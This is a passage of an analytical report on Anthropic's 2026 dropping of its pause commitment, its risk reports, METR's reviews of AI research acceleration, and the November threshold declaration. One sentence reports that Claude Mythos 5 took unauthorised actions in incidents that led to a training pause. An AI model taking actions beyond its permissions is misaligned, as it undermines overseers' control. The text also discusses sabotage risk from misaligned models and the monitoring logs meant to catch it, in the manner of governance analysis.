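No developer appears to have formally invoked an escape clause by early December 2026. In February, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused for safety while others continued, "has not yet arisen". OpenAI tightened its controls when it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. OpenAI's clause and both of Anthropic's earlier ones called for some public acknowledgement, so using one secretly would have broken the company's own policy.

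This is only weak evidence that competition has not affected safeguards. A company can rewrite its policy before it needs the clause, as Anthropic did, and so avoid declaring an emergency. Karnofsky considered waiting until Anthropic had to invoke the clause, but feared that nobody would be alarmed and that other developers would learn they could scrap their commitments when these became inconvenient.

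Version 3 still requires some openness. If Anthropic thinks the industry's AI systems pose a high risk and justifies going ahead partly because competitors would create much of that risk anyway, it must explain this in a published risk report. It must also compare its safeguards with its competitors' as far as it can and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. A company in the zone of ambiguity could make such a disclosure honestly, though it is less dramatic than METR's declaration that scaling is no longer safe.

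On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Nine months earlier, Anthropic had declined to promise that it would pause regardless of its competitors. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the risks of AI depend partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. The pause is evidence that a leading company will sometimes hold back voluntarily. But it tests the argument about losing the lead less well than a pause in development would, because a company can stop selling new models and still keep improving them.

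## The withdrawal of Anthropic's pause commitment in February 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow its safety procedures (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). The commitment remained in the policy for almost two and a half years, until Anthropic published version 3.0 without it on 24 February 2026.

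The withdrawal is the fullest test so far of whether a conditional commitment lasts. Anthropic had published the first policy of this kind and had already put the promised safeguards in place once, at ASL-3. It then dropped the most demanding part, the pause commitment, before it judged that any of its models had reached a higher threshold.

### What Anthropic removed and what it kept

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks every leading developer should do. Anthropic calls the second group "industry-wide recommendations" and writes that it cannot commit to following them on its own. Some of the company's old promises are now among these recommendations.

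| | Before 24 February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Late safeguards | Anthropic pauses or delays the model | Anthropic promises to wait in only two situations, both of which depend on competitors |
| ASL-3 protections | Anthropic must have them | Anthropic promises to maintain or improve them |
| Protection of model weights against hostile states | Anthropic's own commitment at higher thresholds | A recommendation for the whole industry |
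| AI research | One threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work and a higher one for dramatically speeding up AI progress | A single threshold, for compressing two years of progress into one |
| Risks from misaligned models | Anthropic must make a written case, at the lower AI research threshold, that it has dealt with them | Anthropic recommends that every developer make a "strong argument" at the single threshold |

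The gap between Anthropic's plan and its recommendation is clearest for new kinds of biological weapon. If a model could help a team of experts make something far deadlier than COVID-19, Anthropic recommends that the model's developer show that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to jailbreak or steal it. Anthropic's own plan is to extend ASL-3-strength protections to more kinds of request and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to biological attacks.

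As GovAI stresses, Anthropic didn't lower any protection already in force. It also kept its internal safety officer, its channel for staff to report breaches anonymously, and a roughly annual outside check on whether it follows its own procedures. But it removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks without explaining why. GovAI guesses that the company no longer thought them likely to cause a catastrophe.

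### What replaced the pause

Anthropic added two kinds of document. One, the *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, lists goals that the company will publicly grade itself on but doesn't treat as hard commitments. Anthropic's goals include launching ambitious research projects on security and becoming better at finding weaknesses in its own systems than the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic can change the goals, but it promises to try not to lower one just because the company missed it.

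Karnofsky thinks people work harder towards a difficult goal they can reach than towards one they can't. As an analogy, he says he runs five kilometres faster when he tries to beat his personal record than when he tries to beat the world record. He concedes that embarrassment and a bad performance review are weaker threats than having to stop training models, but he thinks they are still enough to get things done.

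The other new document is a *Risk Report*, due every three to six months. It covers all of Anthropic's public models, plus any internal model that poses significant extra risk, and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify that risk.

Anthropic must get outside review of a report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and is redacted so heavily that readers can't judge its conclusions. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, who can't have a financial interest in the company and have 30 days to publish their comments. Karnofsky would have liked the requirement to apply somewhat earlier, but he explains that almost nobody has experience of such reviews and that a careless reviewer could do a lot of damage.

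These documents can embarrass Anthropic but cannot stop a release. A companion post, also titled *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects mainly that the policy sets no requirement a model must meet before deployment. The safety officer still has to approve releases, but no longer has a fixed standard that would require a refusal.

### Anthropic's three reasons

In its announcement, Anthropic reviewed its 2023 hopes for the policy. It thought the policy had sped up its own safety work and had led rivals to publish similar frameworks. But the policy had done little to create agreement about how dangerous the models were, which Anthropic blamed on a combination of three problems.

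The thresholds turned out to be ambiguous, so Anthropic had no clear evidence of a crossed threshold. It had expected to use such evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act too. It supported a long laboratory trial in biology, but the results were still unclear, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

The political climate had also turned against regulation. Anthropic wrote that policymakers now cared more about competitiveness and economic growth, and that safety had made little headway in the US federal government. Karnofsky points out that the first policy was written in 2023, when hopes for strict regulation were near their peak, a few months after Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton first warned the public about catastrophic risks.

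Finally, Anthropic thought it might be impossible to meet the later requirements alone. It gave the example of SL5, the highest security level defined by the research organisation RAND. SL5 is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hackers. RAND describes it as "currently not possible" and expects that achieving it would require help from national security agencies.

RAND's remark about SL5 doesn't show that SL4, one level lower, is out of reach. According to GovAI, the old policy's next security standard corresponded to SL4, which is also roughly what Anthropic now recommends to the industry at its AI research threshold. Karnofsky's argument is more relevant. He sees no plausible way to protect models against state-backed attackers within about two years, except by pausing development, perhaps for years, or by restricting the models so heavily that the effect would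 be similar.

The burden of the later safeguards is the most important of the three reasons. Anthropic activated ASL-3 as a precaution despite the ambiguity, and it could have done the same at the next level if the safeguards had been manageable. But ambiguity matters much more when the safeguards might mean a pause of several years, because the company would be making an enormous sacrifice without evidence that could persuade anyone else to join in.

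### How close the models were

Anthropic had difficulty ruling out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the AI research threshold that the company dropped, which suggests that its models of early 2026 were close to that threshold. The news blog of AI CERTs, a company that sells certifications, reported that the automated tests for ruling out dangerous abilities had "saturated", meaning the model scored so well that the tests could no longer show it lacked those abilities.

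If Opus 4.6 had crossed that threshold, the old policy wouldn't have automatically stopped development. Anthropic would have had to write its case about misaligned models, which could have been difficult but wouldn't necessarily have taken years. The threat of a long pause came from two higher thresholds, one for dramatically faster AI progress and one for more advanced biological and chemical weapons.

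Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's leadership saw a "reasonable probability" that models would cross these thresholds within two years, but he doesn't give a number. In the earlier worked example, a signer who could easily amend the promise had reason to do so once his probability estimate passed 20 percent, and "reasonable" could well mean more than that.

Anthropic merged the two AI research thresholds by keeping the more distant one and removing the nearer one, just as it was becoming hard to tell whether models had crossed the nearer one. It partly made up for this with a new category, "high-stakes sabotage", which covers models so heavily relied on, and with so much access to sensitive systems, that they could plausibly do lasting damage if misaligned. Anthropic promises that its *Risk Reports* will describe this risk and how it is monitored. It also acknowledges that adding earlier AI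 research thresholds with lighter requirements might be sensible.

### Early exit or correction of a mistake

Both the timing of the withdrawal and the choice of terms fit the prediction that signers will weaken burdensome terms as they come to expect the trigger sooner. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections, which it had already built at reasonable cost, and removed the pause and the stronger security, which it expected to be very burdensome.

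Karnofsky describes the rewrite mainly as a correction of design flaws. He denies that new evidence of danger or a recent realisation that regulation was unlikely prompted it. In his view, the old requirements came from abstract ideas about what would make the risk low, without enough thought about what a company could do. He says they distorted Anthropic's planning, because staff had to choose between trying to meet a standard that was probably out of reach and making modest improvements that might do more good.

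The timeline partly supports his account. He started pushing for the change in February 2025, three months before Anthropic activated ASL-3 and a year before it released Opus 4.6. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom thezvi quotes, recalls staff discussing something like the new policy in January 2025. The company therefore didn't panic over one model's test results. But people who expect to reach a burdensome threshold within a few years have good reason to renegotiate early, so these dates don't rule out an early exit from the commitment.

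Karnofsky and Anthropic also both seem to have foreseen that the standard might be unreachable. Karnofsky admits that when he promoted these policies, he already thought it would be impossible to protect model weights against hostile states if transformative AI came very soon. He supported the standard anyway, hoping people would eventually "figure something out". Anthropic recalls that it also recognised that some of the later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible for one company, and hoped governments would be helping by then.

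Anthropic had in effect counted on governments to act before its commitment required it to pause alone. They did not, and Anthropic withdrew the commitment. "Early exit" and "correction" both fairly describe that decision, and people choose between them largely according to whether they think a lone pause would have made the world safer.

Anthropic's choice of replacements is some evidence for the less flattering description. If the company had only wanted to replace badly designed commitments, it could have offered firm new ones. GovAI suggests that it could have promised a minimum budget or number of staff for its *Roadmap* goals, or required the board to approve any release above a certain capability level. Neither would have been much of a burden. Anthropic did take on new reporting duties, but it mostly chose to keep its freedom of action.

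Karnofsky also considers companies that sign such a commitment just to look good. He expects the commitment to have little effect on them, and expects them to abandon it "at the point where it would clearly bite". He is describing other companies, and argues that many people at Anthropic sincerely want to reduce the risk. But Anthropic also dropped its pause commitment, though its sincerity led it to do so earlier and with a much fuller explanation.

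### Whether the promise was ever binding

Anthropic may have had no commitment to withdraw from, since its policy always allowed revisions and contained an escape clause. Karnofsky says he always expected large changes and is frustrated that people came to treat the first version as a "sacred cow". He would have proposed a far less ambitious version if he had known they would see any loosening as dishonourable.

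Anthropic's staff had told many people something different. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where much of this dispute took place, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens. Some told him Anthropic was ready to pause if it couldn't protect its models from state-backed hackers, the requirement it has now dropped.

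The clearest written example comes from Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic. When a critic complained that the original policy was unclear about when the company would pause, Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear", pointed to the promise in bold type, and called such criticism "exceedingly lazy". He thought there was a substantial chance that the policy would force a pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on this, and by April 2026 the market's probability had fallen to about zero.

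After the rewrite, Hubinger defended his old comments, saying he had claimed only that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that Anthropic wouldn't move them. He agreed that people should now have less confidence in the theory behind such policies, since it had relied heavily on governments turning them into law.

Hubinger's defence is accurate about the wording, because the original complaint was about clarity. But someone who asks when a company will pause also wants to know whether it will, and a reader of that exchange would have concluded that Anthropic would pause.

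Thomas conceded more than Hubinger did. He said that much of the first policy's text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, had made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they turned out to be. He called this poor judgement and included himself in the criticism. He also accepted that the policy had helped recruit people who cared about safety. These admissions are strong evidence that the critics didn't invent the promise, because Thomas is an employee who supports the new policy and has little to gain by making them.

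The promise also had some force inside the company. Karnofsky rejects the idea that Anthropic could revise its policy whenever it liked, and describes the rewrite as laborious and taking about a year. An empty promise would not have taken so much work to remove, although that work was trivial compared with a pause that might have lasted for years.

The board approved the change in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. No outside body had to agree, and the people who had relied on the promise had no vote.

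### Why a company that expected powerful AI soon withdrew

So far, the signer most likely to abandon a commitment has been an optimist who never expected it to require a sacrifice. Anthropic's leaders weren't optimists in this sense. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) records that Amodei repeatedly warned that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. He and three other senior figures at the company had also signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI.

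Amodei was no less worried about AI when Anthropic withdrew the commitment. A month earlier, he had published a 38-page essay warning of an imminent "real danger" that superhuman AI would cause civilisation-level damage without a quick and intelligent response (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). By the definitions used so far, he was a pessimist who broke the deal.

Opposed forecasts therefore can't explain the failure by themselves. The worked example was incomplete because it treated the harm that the safeguards avert as fixed. The pessimist thought they would avert 400, and still wanted them when the cost rose to 300. But suppose they avert that much only if all the leading companies adopt them, and one company's safeguards alone avert only 80. She would then lose 220 by complying alone, so she would leave unless leaving cost her at least that much.

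Expecting powerful AI soon can even make pausing alone look worse. A company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals will see its loss of influence as a danger to the world, on top of the lost income. It could lose most of that influence by pausing for a year if it expects the decisive period within two years, but it would have plenty of time to catch up if it expected that period in 2050.

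This reasoning is convenient for the company and hard for outsiders to check. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected, in a comment that thezvi quotes, that a company which has decided the race is better with it taking part "can never decide not to race". That is slightly too strong, because the argument weakens if rivals become more careful or the company's own models become the main danger, but the company itself judges when either has happened.

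### GovAI's three options and other reactions

GovAI considered three options for Anthropic. It could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause when the time came, despite the temptation to play down its own risk. Or it could have dropped the promise, explained why, and offered something else. GovAI preferred the third option.

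Its authors at first disliked the rewrite, mainly because they thought Anthropic was now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They gradually changed their minds, partly because they had never really expected the company to pause, and partly because they valued the new reports, especially those on internal models. They still worried that Anthropic would be assessing itself. They concluded that whether the change does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies respond.

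GovAI's comparison is fair within its limits, but it starts in 2026, when Anthropic had already benefited from the promise for more than two years. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company responsible for breaking its promise. Those views are compatible, because if a company faces no consequences for withdrawing a promise whenever keeping it becomes unwise, people will have little reason to trust its next one.

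Other critics were more worried about the consequences for safety:

- Chris Painter of METR liked the emphasis on open reporting but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm.
- The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described a vicious cycle in which weaker commitments speed up AI development, and faster development then encourages companies to weaken their commitments further.
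- Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, had never been impressed by the policy. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she argues that it focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm that chatbots already do, and that the company was now dropping a "veneer of safety".

GovAI also feared that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without adopting the new reporting. In July, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported a general retreat. This is consistent with GovAI's fear, but the article doesn't show that any company was imitating Anthropic, and one of its prominent examples, companies' growing willingness to work with the military, has little to do with pausing.

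GovAI argued that a company which blames a collective problem should campaign harder for rules that bind everyone. Anthropic moved in that direction in June, when, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, it called for the world to have the "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development".

### Delays without a promise

Shortly before Anthropic changed its policy, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators, Semafor reported. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", but Anthropic was slowing down within months of the change.

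*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. On 30 November, Amodei revealed that, besides holding back finished models, Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of the delay.

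These delays count against the idea that Anthropic withdrew because it had stopped caring about the risk. They are much weaker evidence about whether it would have kept the old promise, since Karnofsky feared a pause lasting years and these lasted weeks. In April, thezvi promised to admit being wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and lost something important by doing so, but six weeks is probably too short to settle the matter.

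The withdrawal still damaged Anthropic's reputation. On 18 November, the day before the company went public, a coalition led by the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning about it, and of using safety as a brand even as it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". By 24 November, more than 1,000 people had signed, including Nobel laureates and winners of the Turing Award and the Fields Medal, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

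"Quietly" is an unfair description of the February rewrite, which Anthropic announced and explained at length, though it better fits the May 2025 footnote. The signatures are hard to interpret. Nate Soares, who wants the world to stop building superhuman AI, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who is best known for wanting to speed up its development, so they almost certainly have different complaints about the missing pause. Mongin's warning about people who agree for opposite reasons applies to Anthropic's critics as much as to the people who once welcomed its policy.

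The statement doesn't seem to have cost Anthropic much money. The next day, the company raised more than $81 billion in the largest share offering ever. Nobody knows what it would have raised with the pause commitment still in place, but an exit cost would have to be enormous to deter a company of that size. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose when Amodei announced the delays on 30 November. A short pause may therefore cost a leading company less than its executives had feared.

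## Who decides whether the condition has been met

On 10 November 2026, twenty days before Amodei announced those delays, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. In August it had said publicly that it was still short of the threshold. Outside evaluators had spent eleven weeks examining the company's data, and they did not all agree.

The signers of a conditional commitment agree on which safeguards should apply once a model has a certain capability, but they may not agree on how to tell when it does. A signer who dislikes the safeguards can therefore accept the promise but dispute the evidence that the model has the capability, without admitting to leaving the agreement.

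### From a test score to a declaration

People make choices at each of three steps before a trigger fires. Testers produce a score, experts infer from it what the model could do outside the test, and an official declares whether that amounts to the capability described in the policy.

The testers choose the tasks and how hard to try to draw out a model's best performance. Anthropic's 2023 policy fixed some of this in advance, such as by setting aside 1 percent of compute for drawing out abilities. In October 2024, Anthropic dropped that figure, along with the sixfold safety buffer and the tests it had specified beforehand. Staff instead had to write a case that each model was far enough from the threshold. The company argued that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance, and that fixed tests could miss new dangers. Both points are fair, but the change also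 let people decide what counted as good evidence after seeing the results.

Inferring from the score whether the condition has been met is harder, as biology shows. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of knowledge, but nobody had shown that a beginner with a model could do the practical work. To find out, the company supported a large randomised laboratory trial, in which some people got a model's help and others didn't. In February 2026, Anthropic called the results ambiguous. Karnofsky wrote at the time that, nine months after adopting the ASL-3 safeguards, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

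A good trial can easily leave people disagreeing about whether the condition has been met. Suppose 100 beginners work with a model and 100 without, and 10 in the first group finish the task, compared with 5 in the second. The model seems to have doubled the success rate, which would matter a great deal. But even if the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap of five or more, in either direction, in over a fifth of such trials. An optimist who reported no significant effect and a pessimist who reported that twice as many people succeeded with the model would both be correct. A bigger trial would help, but it would take longer, and the model tested would still be a year old by the time the results came out.

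Finally, someone has to compare the inferred ability with the wording of the threshold. In May 2026, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model now crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist the team would otherwise have to recruit. Perhaps a few hundred such specialists exist. The baseline is a world with only the AI models of 2023. No test measures this directly, so an official has to imagine the team and how it would have managed without the model.

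Companies also have to judge whether the promised safeguards are working. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of that document, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had missed for eleven months. It then raised its past assessment of the biological risk, though to no higher than "low". During those months, the company could have said in good faith that its protections were complete.

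### The pressure to find nothing

Karnofsky has said that when making these judgements under Anthropic's old policy, he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant capabilities and that the safeguards were on track. If the company had declared that a model had crossed one of the two higher thresholds, for weapons or for AI research, it would have had to pause or slow down alone. He thought this could do the company extreme damage while bringing the public little visible benefit.

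He doesn't think the pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions. His admission of the pressure is credible because it is awkward for the company, though he was also using it to argue for loosening the policy. His assurance about the decisions is less credible, because someone under pressure to find nothing will tend to consider the reassuring reading of an ambiguous result reasonable.

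The cost of a declaration can change what a company declares even if nobody lies. Suppose the company thinks there is a probability q that its model has the capability. Declaring this costs D, whether or not it turns out to be right. Staying silent costs F, through harm, lawsuits or embarrassment, but only if the model does have the capability. A company that considers only these costs will declare when

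qF > D

If F is 150 and D is 100, the company will make the declaration only if q is above two thirds. If D is 10 instead, it will do so once q passes about 7 percent. A company that puts q at 50 percent will therefore stay silent in the first case and make the declaration in the second, even though its test results are the same.

Karnofsky similarly expected Anthropic to find it easier to be honest in its *Risk Reports* once it stopped attaching excessive penalties to certain findings.

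A rule about the burden of proof can counter this pressure. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic had to treat a model as over the threshold unless the company could show otherwise, so uncertainty was enough to trigger the safeguards. In version 3.4, in force from July 2026, the AI research threshold is met "if we determine" that it is, so the company can now leave the question open when it is uncertain.

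### A threshold for the pace of AI research

AI companies use their own models to build better ones. The fear is that each model could speed up work on the next until progress is too fast for anyone to check. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it set the threshold at compressing two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

The company then revised this definition in April and again in July. By version 3.4, Anthropic no longer mentioned 2018–2024. It would consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if there was a "dramatic acceleration" of progress. For the second of these, Anthropic must determine that:

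- it observes or expects twice the rate of progress that it would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models;
- the automation of research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power;
- the trend, if it continues, seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

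The July revision settled an argument about whether the threshold is crossed when AI only offsets a slowdown elsewhere. Suppose progress would have fallen by half without AI, and AI restored it to its old rate. AI would then have doubled the pace, but Anthropic wouldn't count this as crossing the threshold, since nothing would suggest that progress was about to run away. This is a sensible reading of the threshold's purpose, but it narrowed the definition four months before the company had to apply it. Anthropic also conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

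Doubling the rate of progress is much harder than doubling what researchers get done. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, researchers would have to do three years of work on algorithms in one.

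Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what this would take in labour. She assumes that progress on algorithms has to go two to three times as fast. Researchers need computing power for their experiments as well as time to think, and in her simple model the two matter equally:

progress on algorithms = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power doesn't grow faster than before, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, so going two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. Researchers also use up the easy discoveries sooner, so they need still more help to keep the new pace. Cotra's rough guess is that Anthropic's researchers would by now have to be working about ten times as fast.

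Impressive figures from inside a company may therefore not settle whether the condition has been met. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa of METR calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' effective output, if each line of code was as good and as concise as before. Kwa (2026) warns that others at METR disagree with both the assumptions and the conclusion. Even if he is right, a bare doubling of output would be far short of Cotra's tenfold.

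### Two risk reports

Anthropic's first *Risk Report*, in February 2026, argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was "very low". METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, concluded that the report didn't adequately support this. The model had done so well on most of the tests that those tests could no longer show any limit to its abilities, and Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR considered the survey weak evidence and expected Anthropic to revise the public report after their exchange.

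The second report came out in August. Anthropic now rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less conviction than before, according to ai.rud.is, because its best tests of research tasks had also stopped being informative. The company said that AI was making its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

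METR was allowed to read the private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes Anthropic as writing there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated from the private report's numbers that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

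"Less than a factor of 2" is true of 1.97, but nobody can measure the pace of AI research to within 2 percent. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The private version described an uncertain estimate that spanned the threshold, whereas the public version placed the company below it.

### METR's two documents of 5 November

METR published two documents about Anthropic on the same day, a review of the August report and a broader study of how fast the company was progressing by October. Anthropic's staff gave about fifteen interviews and shared benchmark scores for unreleased models, but METR couldn't try those models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

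In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But they thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold by then. Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not.

For the October study, most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The judgement applied to well-specified tasks, where the goal is clear and someone can grade the result. The team based part of its judgement on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks, and the result depended heavily on how they did the calculation.

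| Measure | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's leading indicator in August, as calculated by METR | 1.97 |
| Index scores of Anthropic's models since October 2025 | 1.9, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same index under other reasonable assumptions | from 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The same index with every developer's models included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team |
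| Employees' own estimates of how much faster they work | about 12 |

METR had two explanations for the 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, making the later rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic might tune its models to the benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR treated the employees' figure, which came from informal polls on the company's chat system, as very loose evidence. That figure is close to Cotra's tenfold.

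The measured speed-up also depends on the comparison period. The policy compares progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much. If that rate was 12 points a year on the index and progress since METR's earlier period has been 19 points a year, the speed-up is about 1.6. If the index rose by only 10 points a year in METR's earlier period, using that period as the baseline would give 1.9. METR noted that a slow stretch before late 2025 could exaggerate the later increase.

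It is also unclear how much of the speed-up came from AI. METR's subjective estimate for October was about 80 percent, and it thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's employees had no consensus on AI's share.

Readers couldn't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers go faster. METR kept control of its conclusions and could say where a redaction mattered, but acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for carrying out the policy, replied that many of the conclusions matched his own, and admitted that the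 redactions made them harder to verify.

There is a good reason for the secrecy, since a method for speeding up AI research would be dangerous in the hands of a careless rival. The secrecy is also commercially convenient. Either way, an outside evaluator who has seen the evidence can publish its conclusions but not the evidence behind them.

Readers of the published study drew different conclusions. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026), the blogger quoted earlier as thezvi, was surprised that others found the result surprising. He pointed out that Anthropic's own published estimates had recently risen from at least 1.5 to about 1.7. The figure reached 1.9 only when METR added unreleased models, which outsiders would otherwise have known nothing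 about. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that even public models were becoming harder to measure.

### A declaration in the share prospectus

Anthropic made its declaration in the prospectus for its share sale, the document in which a company describes its business and risks to investors. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) compared the successive versions.

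On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's documents appeared three days later. On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and wrote in the system card that it didn't consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The model didn't seem close to replacing all of Anthropic's researchers.

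The next day, Anthropic filed another version of the prospectus. It removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold, and said instead that it had met the threshold. It based this claim on its overall pace and its expectations of later models, not on observations of its existing models.

Zinner points out that the system card and the prospectus are consistent, because the card is about one model and the prospectus about where the company's research is heading. The policy also allows this kind of declaration, since its condition is that Anthropic "observe or expect" a doubling.

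A company has good reason to act on expectations, because benchmark scores reflect how fast researchers were working months earlier, when they built the tested models. If it waited until it could see a doubling in the scores, it would act late, which is the problem Anthropic had just described to its investors.

But a forecast is even harder to check than a measurement. Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR had seen some of the company's forecasts for future models, and Anthropic had redacted those too. The public knows the company has made a determination but has almost no way to judge whether it was right, early or late. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

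### What the declaration required

Under the policy Anthropic replaced in February, a declaration that AI was dramatically speeding up research could have meant a long pause. The November declaration had much milder consequences because version 3.4 of the policy was in force.

| Part of version 3.4 | What follows once the threshold is met |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own plans | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development that AI then searches for suspicious behaviour, and systematic tests of whether models behave as intended |
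| *Risk Reports* | Anthropic must say whether it has crossed the threshold and, where relevant, whether it meets the standards it recommends to the industry |
| Outside review | Compulsory for a heavily redacted report that covers a "highly capable" model |
| Delay | Compulsory only if Anthropic has a clear lead or strong evidence that all its relevant competitors are careful |
| Recommendations to the industry | No obligation to follow them alone |

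The recommendations are far stricter than the plans. At this threshold, Anthropic thinks a developer should be able to show that no malicious insider, not even its chief executive, could use its models to help cause a catastrophe.

Even the compulsory parts may not have applied immediately. The pace of the company's research can meet the threshold, but the rules on outside review and delay apply to a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic has concluded crosses the threshold. The day before, Anthropic had said that its newest released model did not cross it. The rule for a company with a clear lead also covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", but only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model.

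Under another deadline, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis of an internal model that poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. The 30 days start with a finding about a particular model, but Anthropic had made a forecast about several. The next regular *Risk Report* was due between mid-November and mid-February.

Outside review could become the most useful of these requirements. METR's two reviews had been voluntary. In April, Anthropic had also given its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request reviews and approve the reviewers, so the company's executives no longer had sole control over outside review.

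Anthropic first said that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold, and that it would publish more. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company was holding back new models and delaying the training of the next one. The timing suggests that this decision was connected to the declaration that the threshold had been met. But the policy required a delay only in the two situations that depend on competitors. Otherwise, it said only that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing if that would make its models safer. If a pessimist got what she wanted, it was probably due more to the judgement of Anthropic's leaders that month than to the declaration.

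### Whether the lower cost made it easier to declare

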